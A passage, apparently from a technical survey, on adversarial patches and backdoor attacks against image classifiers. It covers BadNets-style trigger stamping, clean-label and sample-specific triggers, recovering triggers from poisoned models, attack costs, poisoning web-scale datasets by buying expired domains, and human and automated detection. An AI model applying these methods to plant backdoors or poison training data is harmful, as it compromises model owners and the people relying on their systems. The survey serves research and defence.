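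Patches can also affect systems that build on such encoders. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) placed patches on bus shelters and billboards in a driving simulator. They attacked three models that take images of the road and output a recommended action in words, such as "brake". A patch made for one model kept 73% to 91% of its effectiveness on another. Transfer was strongest between models that Fernandez and colleagues describe as sharing CLIP-based encoders, although three models are too few to establish that the shared encoders are the cause.

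### Traffic signs and real cars

A physical attack almost has to be reusable. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* that an attacker cannot normally make a new patch for every frame of a video, so the same patch has to work as the distance, angle and background change. Their patch, a grid of curved lines for infrared cameras, made several models worse at classifying and describing the camera's images.

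In the best-known early example, published in 2017 and 2018, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on stop signs so that a classifier labelled them as speed limit signs. Such stickers are designed for one type of sign but have to work in many photographs of it, so they are more general than a patch for one image and less general than a fully universal patch. Unlike backdoor stickers, they work without tampering with the model. Karmon and colleagues argue that signs are an easy target because they consist largely of plain coloured shapes and a few rectangular stickers can disturb the features that identify them.

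Commercial cars have been harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 on an empty rooftop car park. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs with three published attacks, including the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. They developed each attack using two public object detectors because they could not see inside the cars' systems.

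Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. One of the two successful attacks used Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, which had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in the original tests. An attack's success rate on research models could thus be much higher or lower than its success rate on a particular car.

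Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. They showed a sign to each parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are ten such moments and the patch has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once, which happens 65% of the time even if the chance at each moment is 10%.

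When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with white-box access. But memory cannot explain all the failed attacks in their road tests, because all six attacks failed on the one car without it, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the surrogate models and the cars' own detectors probably also matter.

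In 2026, a patterned wrap on a Toyota's bodywork hid the car from a Flock number-plate camera only once the windows were covered too, according to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026). However, TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) had quoted the designer as saying that his patterns defeat 11 open-source detection algorithms. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, watched a patterned shirt hide a person from YOLO. Both the wrap and the shirt target object detectors, not image classifiers.

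## Backdoor triggers planted during training

Someone who can tamper with a classifier's training doesn't have to discover a pattern that fools it, because the classifier can learn to respond to a pattern chosen in advance. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the basic method:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a small yellow square, and a target label.
2. Copy a random selection of training images and stamp the trigger on the copies.
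3. Give the copies the target label and add them to the training set.
4. Train the network as usual.

Many later attacks alter existing training images instead of adding copies. Stamping replaces the pixels in a small region of the image with the pattern p, just as pasting in a universal patch does.

With a universal patch, the weights θ stay fixed and the attacker searches for the pattern p. With a backdoor, p stays fixed and training searches for the weights that minimise

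Σ L(θ, x, y) + Σ L(θ, x′, t)

The first sum covers the ordinary training images with their labels y, and the second covers the stamped images x′ with the target label t. The attacker doesn't have to compute any gradients, because the victim's training run computes them.

### Why almost any pattern works

In the toy classifier with the score x₁·x₂ − 2·x₃, the fixed pattern x₃ = 0.2 failed on the image (1, 0.5), which stayed A. If an attacker adds copies of such images to the training set with x₃ = 0.2 and the label B, the loss on these copies falls as the weight on x₃ becomes more negative. Once the weight passes −2.5, the pattern changes the image (1, 0.5) to B too. Training on the clean images doesn't counteract this change, because x₃ is zero in all of them and its weight doesn't affect their scores.

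A real network is in much the same position. The stamped images share only the stamp and the label, so the stamp is the easiest cue for that label. If the stamp almost never occurs in clean images, learning it does not reduce accuracy on them. In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues confirmed that the stamp was absent from clean images by checking that the corner where they put it was dark in every one.

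The trigger pattern has little effect on a network without a backdoor. A yellow square on road signs lowered the accuracy of a clean network from 90.0% to 82.0%, and that of a backdoored one from 86.4% to 1.3%. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, added the triggers from four attacks to images and found that clean networks predicted the target label about as often as expected by chance.

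However, some patterns are harder to plant than others. In a face recognition experiment, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) found that black-framed glasses required ten times as many poisoned images as purple sunglasses to reach the same attack success rate. People often wear dark-framed glasses, which may be why the network was slower to learn them as a trigger.

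### Handwritten digits and road signs

Gu and colleagues began with a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 99.5% accuracy. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image. They used it to train 90 backdoored networks, one for each pairing of a true digit with a different target digit. The networks failed to output the attacker's target label for at most 0.09% of digits stamped with the trigger. Their error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the original network's.

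In an all-to-all attack, the trigger was meant to make the network label each digit as the next one, so that a 3 stamped with the trigger would be classified as a 4. The average error on stamped digits, measured against these labels, was 0.56%. The error on clean digits was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained without the backdoor. A targeted universal perturbation largely overrides the content of the photograph, but this trigger cannot, because the network must still recognise the digit to output the next one. The first layer of the backdoored networks contained filters that seemed to detect only the trigger.

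The road-sign experiment used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions of an image and then classifies what is in each. The network classified US signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The backdoor was meant to make the classification stage mislabel stop signs. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
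|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored networks would pass a buyer's tests. This holds if the buyer checks only average accuracy, but one who knew a clean network's accuracy on each class might notice that the network with the bomb trigger was 12 points less accurate on speed limit signs.

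They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but they did not need to print anything or adjust any colours.

The backdoor partly survived when the US network was retrained on Swedish traffic signs. A user adapting the network this way might keep its convolutional layers and retrain only the later, fully connected ones. The convolutional layers included three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present, and retraining left them intact. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. A Swedish network built from a US network without the backdoor correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of those with the trigger.

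Because the Swedish classes were new, the attacker could no longer choose which wrong label the trigger produced and could only cause errors. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before releasing the US network lowered accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

### Planting a trigger through code or weights

An attacker can leave the training set alone and tamper with the program that trains on it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put their malicious code in the function that computes the loss. For each batch of images, the code makes stamped copies in memory and works out one loss for the ordinary task and one for the backdoor. It then returns a weighted sum:

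loss = α₀ · (ordinary loss) + α₁ · (backdoor loss)

The attacker never sees the data or the finished model and can't tune the weights on the ordinary and backdoor gradients by hand, so the code picks the positive weights, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor's is ten times as long, the backdoor gets a weight of about 0.01, which keeps it from outweighing the ordinary task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted their single-pixel ImageNet trigger this way. They also made a model that counts the faces in a photograph secretly identify particular people.

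Other attackers edit a model's weights after training. Abbasi and colleagues cite a 2025 attack in which changing a single bit in memory was enough to create a backdoor.

### Fainter triggers and honest labels

A yellow square with the wrong label is easy to spot for anyone who looks through the training images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* made the trigger less conspicuous by blending it into the picture:

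x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·p

With a blend ratio of α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. The attacker can use a small α in the training images, which people might inspect, and a larger one when the model is in use. Accuracy on the standard test set stayed at 97.5% to 98%, about the same as without poisoning. A blend of 0.2 can still change a pixel by up to 51 brightness levels, five times the usual limit for universal perturbations. A blended trigger is therefore not necessarily fainter than a pattern that an attacker finds for an unpoisoned model.

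Blending leaves the wrong labels in place. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) divides backdoor attacks into dirty-label attacks, which add the trigger to images of other classes and relabel them as the target class, and clean-label attacks, which add it only to images that already belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", a clean-label attacker adds the trigger to pictures of birds and keeps their labels.

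Stamping the trigger on the bird pictures would achieve little by itself, because the network can recognise the birds without it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes two ways to make the birds harder to recognise before stamping them. One uses a generative network to blend each bird slightly towards another class. The other uses a separately trained model to compute an adversarial perturbation for each picture, so that per-input perturbations help plant a fixed trigger. A person still sees a bird, but the trigger becomes a more reliable cue for the network than the bird's own features.

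A related method, the hidden trigger attack, keeps the trigger out of the training set. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attacker slightly alters pictures of the target class until their internal features resemble those of pictures with the trigger. The network learns to link these features to the target label, and the attacker later exploits that link by adding the visible trigger to a picture.

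Clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels, need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that mislabel them and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). They can also be hard to reproduce. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter had trouble with the label-consistent attack on ImageNet until they started from networks already trained to resist adversarial examples. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* targets training sets that include artificial images and hides the trigger in the internal representation from which Stable Diffusion generates them.

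### Triggers that are already in the picture

In images, a semantic trigger could be an unusual car colour, with the attacker training the model to misclassify cars of that colour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the feature has to be rare. The main task and the backdoor task assign different labels to the same inputs, so a backdoor that responded to every white car would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy on cars.

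*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that, without strong assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature. A model may learn on its own to rely on hats or backgrounds, and an attacker who notices this can exploit it without altering the training set. Like a universal patch, this is a weakness the attacker finds rather than plants. However, someone who has only the training images may be unable to tell such a feature from a planted trigger.

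### A trigger for every class

Most backdoors have a single target label. In *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) sought a backdoor that would let the attacker choose any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at the time of use. "Universal" refers here to the choice of target, since an ordinary backdoor trigger already works on almost any image. Planting 1,000 unrelated triggers would mean poisoning over 10% of the data, because conventional attacks need hundreds of poisoned images for each target class.

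Schneider and colleagues avoided this by giving similar classes similar triggers:

1. Run 25 pictures of each class through a public classifier and record their internal features.
2. Compress the features to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes.
3. For each class, write a 1 wherever its average is above the centre of all the class averages, and a 0 elsewhere.
4. Draw these 30 bits as a grid of black and white squares, 8 pixels wide, and stamp it on the pictures that will carry that class's label.

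The grid covers 3.8% of the image. Similar classes share most of their squares, so each poisoned image also helps the network learn the triggers of related classes. Schneider and colleagues tested this by poisoning one image for each of 100 classes and adding more poisoned images only for the other 900. The attack's success rate on the 100 classes rose from almost zero to over 70%.

They compared their grids with random coloured ones of the same size:

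| Poisoned images | Share of training data | Success with related grids | Success with random grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

The first row shows that an arbitrary pattern works if the attacker can poison enough images, but a well-designed one needs fewer. With two poisoned images per class, the network learned the related grids but not the random ones. With eight per class, it learned the random grids perfectly but reached only about 96% on the related ones, because 30 bits were too few to tell all the classes apart.

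The advantage of related grids over random ones grows with the number of classes. With 12,000 poisoned images and 4,000 classes, the related grids succeeded 91.75% of the time and the random ones 0.03%. With 6,000 classes, the related grids still succeeded 47.31% of the time. The network learned the related grids gradually, alongside the ordinary classes. It seems to have learned the random grids only late in training, when it began to memorise individual images, so stopping training a little early could prevent the random-grid backdoor.

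### A new trigger for every image

A shared trigger is convenient for the attacker, but it gives a defender one pattern to look for. To avoid this, Nguyen and Tran's *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) trains a generator network g to produce a different trigger g(x) for each image x. The trigger must activate the backdoor on x and on no other image.

They train the generator and the classifier together. For each training image, the program picks one of three modes at random:

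- In attack mode (10% of the time), the image gets its own trigger and the target label.
- In cross-trigger mode (10%), it gets a trigger made for a different image but keeps its correct label.
- In clean mode (80%), it gets no trigger and keeps its correct label.

They also add a penalty for drawing similar triggers on different images:

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

If two images are 10 units apart and their triggers are only 0.1 units apart, the penalty is 100. If the triggers are 5 units apart, the penalty is 2.

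| Data set | Attack success rate with own trigger | Accuracy with another image's trigger | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 88.2% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | 99.5% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| German road signs (GTSRB) | 99.8% | 96.8% | 99.3% |

Both additions were necessary. Without cross-trigger mode, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images stamped with another image's trigger was about 10%, so the triggers were interchangeable even though they looked different. Without the penalty, the generator produced the same pattern every time. The classifier then had to give identical stamped images both the target label and their correct labels, and it failed to learn either task.

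A classifier trained this way responds to a trigger only on the image it was generated for, much as a per-input perturbation works only on its own photograph. But the attacker gets the trigger from one pass through the generator, without a search or access to the classifier's gradients. The triggers also withstand image processing better. Shrinking and enlarging pictures disabled more than half of the DeepFool perturbations on AlexNet, whereas smoothing the CIFAR-10 images until clean accuracy fell to 35% left this backdoor's success rate above 99%. Nguyen and Tran admit that their triggers look unnatural.

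Their attacker has to control the whole training process. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that only requires poisoning the training data. It uses an existing network designed to hide messages in pictures. An encoder adds faint noise that carries a short text, such as the name of the target class, and a decoder learns to read the text back. The noise depends on the picture, so every image gets a different trigger. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of pictures from 200 ImageNet classes, and with 2% poisoned it succeeded on more than 95%.

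These triggers are less closely tied to their images than Nguyen and Tran's. Moving one to another picture reduced the success rate to 23.3% on ImageNet, which is still far above chance with 200 classes. On photographs of faces, a moved trigger worked 98.1% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that faces resemble each other enough for their triggers to be interchangeable. Another probable reason is that nothing in Li and colleagues' training penalises reuse. Nguyen and Tran's triggers also became reusable when they left out cross-trigger mode, so a trigger that looks different on every image isn't necessarily tied to its image.

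### Triggers that nobody planted

Sun and colleagues showed that someone who has a poisoned model, but neither the original trigger nor the training data, can often make another trigger that works just as well. Keeping the trigger secret therefore doesn't ensure that only the attacker can use the backdoor.

An ordinary adversarial perturbation computed on a poisoned model looks like noise and reveals little about the trigger. Sun and colleagues put a noise-removing network in front of the classifier and averaged its predictions over many noisy copies of each image. This makes the classifier less sensitive to meaningless detail, so perturbations that fool it must contain visible patterns. When they computed large perturbations for a few images, patches of strong colour stood out, often in the colours of the original trigger. A person then either cropped one of these patches or used its main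 colour to make a square of 30 by 30 pixels.

They tested the squares on classifiers with five ImageNet classes. The table compares these squares with the attacker's original trigger and with squares cropped at random from the same perturbed images.

| How the attacker planted the trigger | Original trigger | Recovered trigger | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* method | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
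| Hidden trigger | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Label-consistent | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

The original triggers were not very strong, so the recovered triggers' advantage over them is less impressive than it sounds. The recovered triggers' own success rates are more informative, especially because these squares looked quite different from the originals and worked on images not used to make them.

Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on clean classifiers to test whether the squares were just universal patches, which exist for clean models too. The resulting squares caused few errors. In a separate study, volunteers with only basic knowledge of machine learning made squares that succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones. Planting one trigger evidently makes many related patterns effective, and these are much easier to find than a patch of the same size for a clean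 model. The method has been shown to work only for patch triggers, not for blended or warped ones.

Abad and colleagues make a similar claim about models from which a defender has removed the known trigger. They compare the network's internal features on clean images with its features on the same images stamped with the trigger, and take the average difference as the backdoor's direction, d. They then use a version of PGD that raises the probability of the target label and also pushes the features along d. On CIFAR-10 models repaired with BAN, the original trigger worked 9% to 21% of the time, but the new perturbations worked 74% to 87% of the time. On models repaired with NAD, the original trigger worked 8% to 10% of the time and the new perturbations 63% to 85%.

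This evidence is weaker than it appears because Abad and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each image. Targeted PGD can also push most images into a chosen class on a network without a backdoor, and they did not run their search on such a network for comparison. On one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, plain PGD aimed at the target label succeeded on 98% of images without using d.

They reply that their perturbations must exploit the backdoor because they follow its direction, d. But their measurements show that moving along d mainly raises the target label's logit, so any successful attack on that label would probably move the features partly in this direction, whether or not a backdoor remained. Untargeted PGD, which pushes an image toward whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, produced the backdoor's target label less often than most other labels, so the planted weakness doesn't seem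 to lie close to ordinary images.

If a single pattern made the repaired network misclassify many images but did not do the same to a network trained without the backdoor, that would be much stronger evidence that the backdoor was still there. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a pattern to future work.

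## What each attack costs

The attacks differ in four kinds of cost:

- **Computation:** the work of finding a perturbation, pattern or trigger.
- **Access to the model** or, for a backdoor, to its training.
- **Access to the image:** whether the attacker has to see and alter the picture before the classifier receives it, and how much time there is to do so.
- **Loss from reuse:** a pattern that must work on many images usually succeeds less often than one made for a single image, or has to be easier to see.

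### A break-even sum

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues pointed out that applying a finished universal perturbation to a new image only requires adding the two together. Almost all of the computation therefore goes into creating the perturbation, while the computation for per-input attacks grows with the number of images.

Suppose a per-input attack takes c gradient passes per image, where one pass means running an image through the network and backpropagating once. If the universal perturbation takes C passes in total, it becomes cheaper after

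n = C / c

images. As an illustration, take a PGD attack with 40 steps and a universal perturbation computed from 10,000 images in five rounds, with one pass per image per round. Then C is 50,000, c is 40, and n is 1,250.

This treats the two attacks as equally successful. If the per-input attack works on 99% of images and the universal perturbation on 80%, the cost per success is equal at

n = 1,250 × 0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1,550

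At that point both attacks have used about 40 passes for each image they fooled.

These figures are assumptions, and the break-even point depends heavily on them. With 10 steps per image instead of 40, the simple break-even rises to 5,000 images. With a sample of 500 images instead of 10,000, it falls to about 63. But the pattern that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed from 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on only a little over 30% of pictures. At a 30% success rate, the two attacks use equal computation per success at about 206 images.

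Shafahi and colleagues needed 482 seconds to compute their GoogLeNet pattern, including 50,000 gradient passes. At that speed, a 40-step attack would take about 0.4 seconds per image, so attacking 1,250 images individually would take as long as computing the pattern, about eight minutes. The 2016 algorithm took 9,856 seconds, which would raise the break-even point to more than 25,000 images.

When a per-input attack is slow, a universal perturbation can take less time overall. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Carlini-Wagner attack takes several minutes per image. If it took three minutes, the 482-second universal perturbation would take less total time from the third image on. This comparison is rough because the times come from different experiments, but both methods are evidently practical for an attacker who has the weights.

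### Why timing matters more

A per-input attacker needs the exact image the classifier will receive and enough time to perturb it. Someone who uploads their own photograph to a website has both.

A per-input attack is much harder on a live camera feed. At 30 frames per second, about twelve frames would pass during a 0.4-second attack. The resulting perturbation would fit a frame that the classifier had already processed, and it might not fit the next one if the camera or the scene had moved.

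An attacker can compute a fixed pattern weeks in advance without knowing which images it will be applied to. A universal perturbation still requires the attacker to alter each picture after it is taken, but a patch does not.

One person with the classifier's weights and some knowledge of machine learning can compute a patch and share the file, and anyone with a printer can then use it. If a thousand people do so, the 50,000 passes average out to 50 per person, little more than an attack on a single image requires.

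If the owner replaces the network, the computation spent on a universal patch may be wasted, because the old patch works only as well as it transfers to the new network. A per-input attacker who has the new weights loses nothing, because every image needs a new computation anyway.

### A generator trained once

Poursaeed and colleagues developed an intermediate method, in which a second neural network learns to produce perturbations. They train this generator as follows:

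1. Feed a training image to the generator, which outputs a perturbation of the same size.
2. Scale the perturbation to the allowed limit, add it to the image and clip the result to the valid range.
3. Run the altered image through the target classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and compute a loss that falls as the attack becomes more successful.
4. Backpropagate through the classifier to the generator and update the generator's weights.

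Once the generator is trained, the attacker can perturb each new image with one pass through it, without computing gradients or querying the classifier. The attacker still has to get the image before the classifier does, but no longer needs much time to perturb it.

The same design can produce a universal perturbation if the generator receives one fixed random pattern instead of a photograph. Comparing the two versions shows fairly directly how much less often the attack succeeds when it reuses one perturbation for every image. The table gives success rates on ImageNet at an L∞ limit of 10.

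| Goal | Classifier | One pattern for all images | New perturbation for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 80.8% |
| Any wrong label | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| Any wrong label | Inception v3 | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| A chosen label | Inception v3 | 52.0% | 89.1% |

The universal perturbation did slightly better on VGG-16 only because the per-image generator had not found the best perturbations. But when the attack had to produce a chosen label, using one perturbation for all images lowered the success rate by 37 percentage points, averaged over ten target classes. Using these two targeted success rates in the earlier calculation would raise the break-even point per success from 1,550 images to about 2,140.

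Poursaeed and colleagues report an average of 0.28 milliseconds per image on a Titan Xp graphics processor, fast enough for live video. But their generators took 133 and 336 milliseconds on street scenes of 1,024 by 512 pixels, in an attack on a network that labels every pixel. These images have perhaps six to ten times as many pixels as an ordinary ImageNet input, too few to explain times that are several hundred times longer or more. The 0.28 milliseconds may be an average over large batches, or may leave out part of the work. Both street-scene times are far below several minutes, but too slow for video at 30 frames per second.

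The generator's training time is not reported, so its break-even point is unknown. If training took 100,000 gradient passes and each use took as much compute as one pass, the generator would use less total compute than a 40-step attack after about 2,560 images.

### Paying in queries

An attacker without the model's weights may have to query the model repeatedly. Estimating a gradient one pixel value at a time would take two queries for each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour picture, or about 300,000 for a single step. Practical attacks need far fewer because they test changes to many pixels at once.

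*Square Attack* (2019) tested its random search, now part of AutoAttack, on three ImageNet classifiers. The next most efficient attack needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries on average. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) addressed the harder case in which the classifier returns only a label. The attack makes small changes to an image at the decision boundary and estimates the direction of the gradient from which changes switch the label. It needed significantly fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks.

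Square Attack is still the standard of comparison. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) introduces RIBA, which performs about as well overall. On the transformer ViT-B/16, RIBA's median query count is much lower. On the convolutional network Inception v3, Square Attack needs fewer queries for most images, though RIBA does better on the difficult ones. The paper attributes this difference to Square Attack's starting pattern, which suits convolutional networks but seems to work poorly on transformers.

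The attacker must repeat these queries for every image, unless several attackers share them. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies users of a platform who pool their queries to change its decisions about them. Pooling reached at most about 83% accuracy. Below that level, it matched users who each ran Square Attack alone, with far fewer queries in total.

A universal perturbation can also spread the work of an attack over many images, but the initial search takes many queries. The evolutionary search by Wang, Khosravy and colleagues needed up to 204,800 classifications (50 × 64 × 64). At an assumed 200 queries per image, that would be enough to run Square Attack on about 1,000 images.

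Queries can also expose the attack. A detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

### Paying in reliability

Transfer removes the queries altogether, but the attacker gets no feedback along the way and can't be sure that the perturbation will work.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues measures the resulting loss of reliability. They tested more than a hundred methods on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an L∞ limit of 16/255, usually with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The targets were seven other undefended networks (three convolutional and four transformer-based) and five defences. The next table shows some of the per-image attacks. Its last column averages results over the seven undefended targets and leaves out ResNet-50, which Wang and colleagues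 include in their own averages.

| Attack | Goal | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Average of seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | Any wrong label | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | Any wrong label | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| LTP, a generator network | Any wrong label | 99.6% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 87.5% |
| OPS | Any wrong label | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |
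| L2T | A chosen label | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% | 77.6% |

The plain attack loses most of its effect on other networks. Even single-step FGSM transfers better, with an average of 28.5%. OPS, which applies random transformations to the surrogate and random changes to the image, loses almost none of its effect. Relying on transfer therefore no longer makes an attack much less reliable, at least against undefended networks, if the attacker accepts any wrong label and a fairly large perturbation budget.

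Making a classifier output a label the attacker chose is still harder. L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, has the highest overall average success rate of the targeted methods, but it succeeded on fewer than 3% of images against four of the five defences. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transfer worse than per-input ones when the attacker wants a particular label.

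Better transfer takes more computation. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks calculate gradients for several altered copies of the image at every step, and they ask researchers to report the extra computation. If an attack took 10 steps and used 20 copies at each, it would need 200 passes per image. The 50,000-pass universal perturbation would then take less computation for more than 250 images, although it would probably fool fewer of the target networks.

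### The price of training access

Choosing a backdoor trigger or stamping it on another image takes almost no effort. The difficult part is getting altered images into the victim's training set.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the price of poisoning training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions or labels, and users download the pictures from the original sites. Some of those sites no longer exist, so anyone can buy their expired domain names and serve different pictures at the old addresses, where the list still gives them the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning because the people who compiled the list and the people who download from it see different pictures.

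In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, or roughly 0.15 cents each. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.1% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile.

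Carlini and colleagues say that attacks on uncurated collections often need to poison only 0.01% of the data. Some backdoors need more, such as Schneider and colleagues' backdoor, which has 1,000 possible targets.

The attacker can't change the captions, so they must buy domains hosting images whose captions already name the desired label. To test whether this is enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave one particular picture the wrong label they had chosen. This result supports the claim that controlling the images is sufficient, but the experiment did not test a backdoor trigger, which has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen.

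The attacker also has to wait for a victim. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten collections and recorded who requested the pictures, without serving any altered ones. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. An attacker could not easily tell which of these downloads would lead to a model worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the collections for signs that someone had already used the method, and found none.

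This route is now partly closed. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six collections published SHA-256 hashes of the images. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Carlini and colleagues also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. When turned on, the check rejects any picture that differs from the original.

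Checking hashes also rejects images that have changed for innocent reasons, since websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would discard about 60% of the images still available. Three collections released after the warning had no hashes.

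*AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the US National Security Agency with the FBI and other agencies, still lists LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable and gives attack costs of $60 to about $1,000. These figures come from the 2023 research and are now three years old. In 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* called poisoning of web-scale collections "increasingly practical" and again described the purchase of expired domains. The method still works against people who download without checking, but hashes are now available for LAION-2B's English and multilingual parts, and checking them protects against it.

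## How each attack can be detected

A defender can test for a universal trigger patch by applying the suspected patch to other images, since a patch that works on almost any image should also work on those. This test is less useful against a per-input perturbation, which usually has little effect on other images. To catch one, the defender has to find traces of it in the attacked image or notice the attacker searching for it.

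### What people notice

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can see these attacks. They ran 20 published attacks on six image collections and collected about 30,000 judgements from computer science students. In one questionnaire, the students saw each attacked image next to the original and said whether the two looked identical. In another, they saw three clean images from the same collection and then judged other images one at a time.

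When the students saw an image next to the original, they noticed 62.0% of faint per-input perturbations and 92.7% of patches. Without the original, they noticed 49.4% of the perturbations and 89.0% of the patches. They wrongly flagged 5.2% of clean images in the first questionnaire, 12.5% in the second, and 23.7% in a third that gave them nothing to compare with.

Detection rates for per-input perturbations varied widely around the average. Students noticed only 23.3% of the Carlini-Wagner attack's images, even when shown next to the originals. Most of the other attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, and the study enlarged the smallest pictures to four times their size, which probably made the noise easier to see. Noise was harder to spot in ImageNet's detailed photographs than in pictures with plain backgrounds.

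All the patches in the study were backdoor triggers, but a universal patch of similar size and contrast should be about as visible, because a viewer sees only the picture. One of the backdoors used a targeted universal perturbation as its trigger, and its average squared change per pixel value was about three times that of PGD. Liu and colleagues report that students noticed 70% to 80% of the backdoors with faint noise, the group that includes this one. Both results fit the larger budgets that universal perturbations usually need.

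A visible change helps detection only if someone looks at the images. Students took about 66 seconds to judge 20 images without seeing the originals, and at that pace one person would need about 1,240 hours to check the 1.35 million images in ImageNet. A visible change may also seem harmless. When the trigger was a photo filter, students noticed it 98.6% of the time when the original was shown beside it, but only 33% to 39% of the time when it wasn't.

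### Measuring the response to one image

A program can measure traces that people miss. One family of detectors compares the network's internal features for an incoming image with those for training images of the class it predicts. Kernel density estimation does this with the score

K(x) = average over xᵢ of exp( −‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(x)‖² / σ² )

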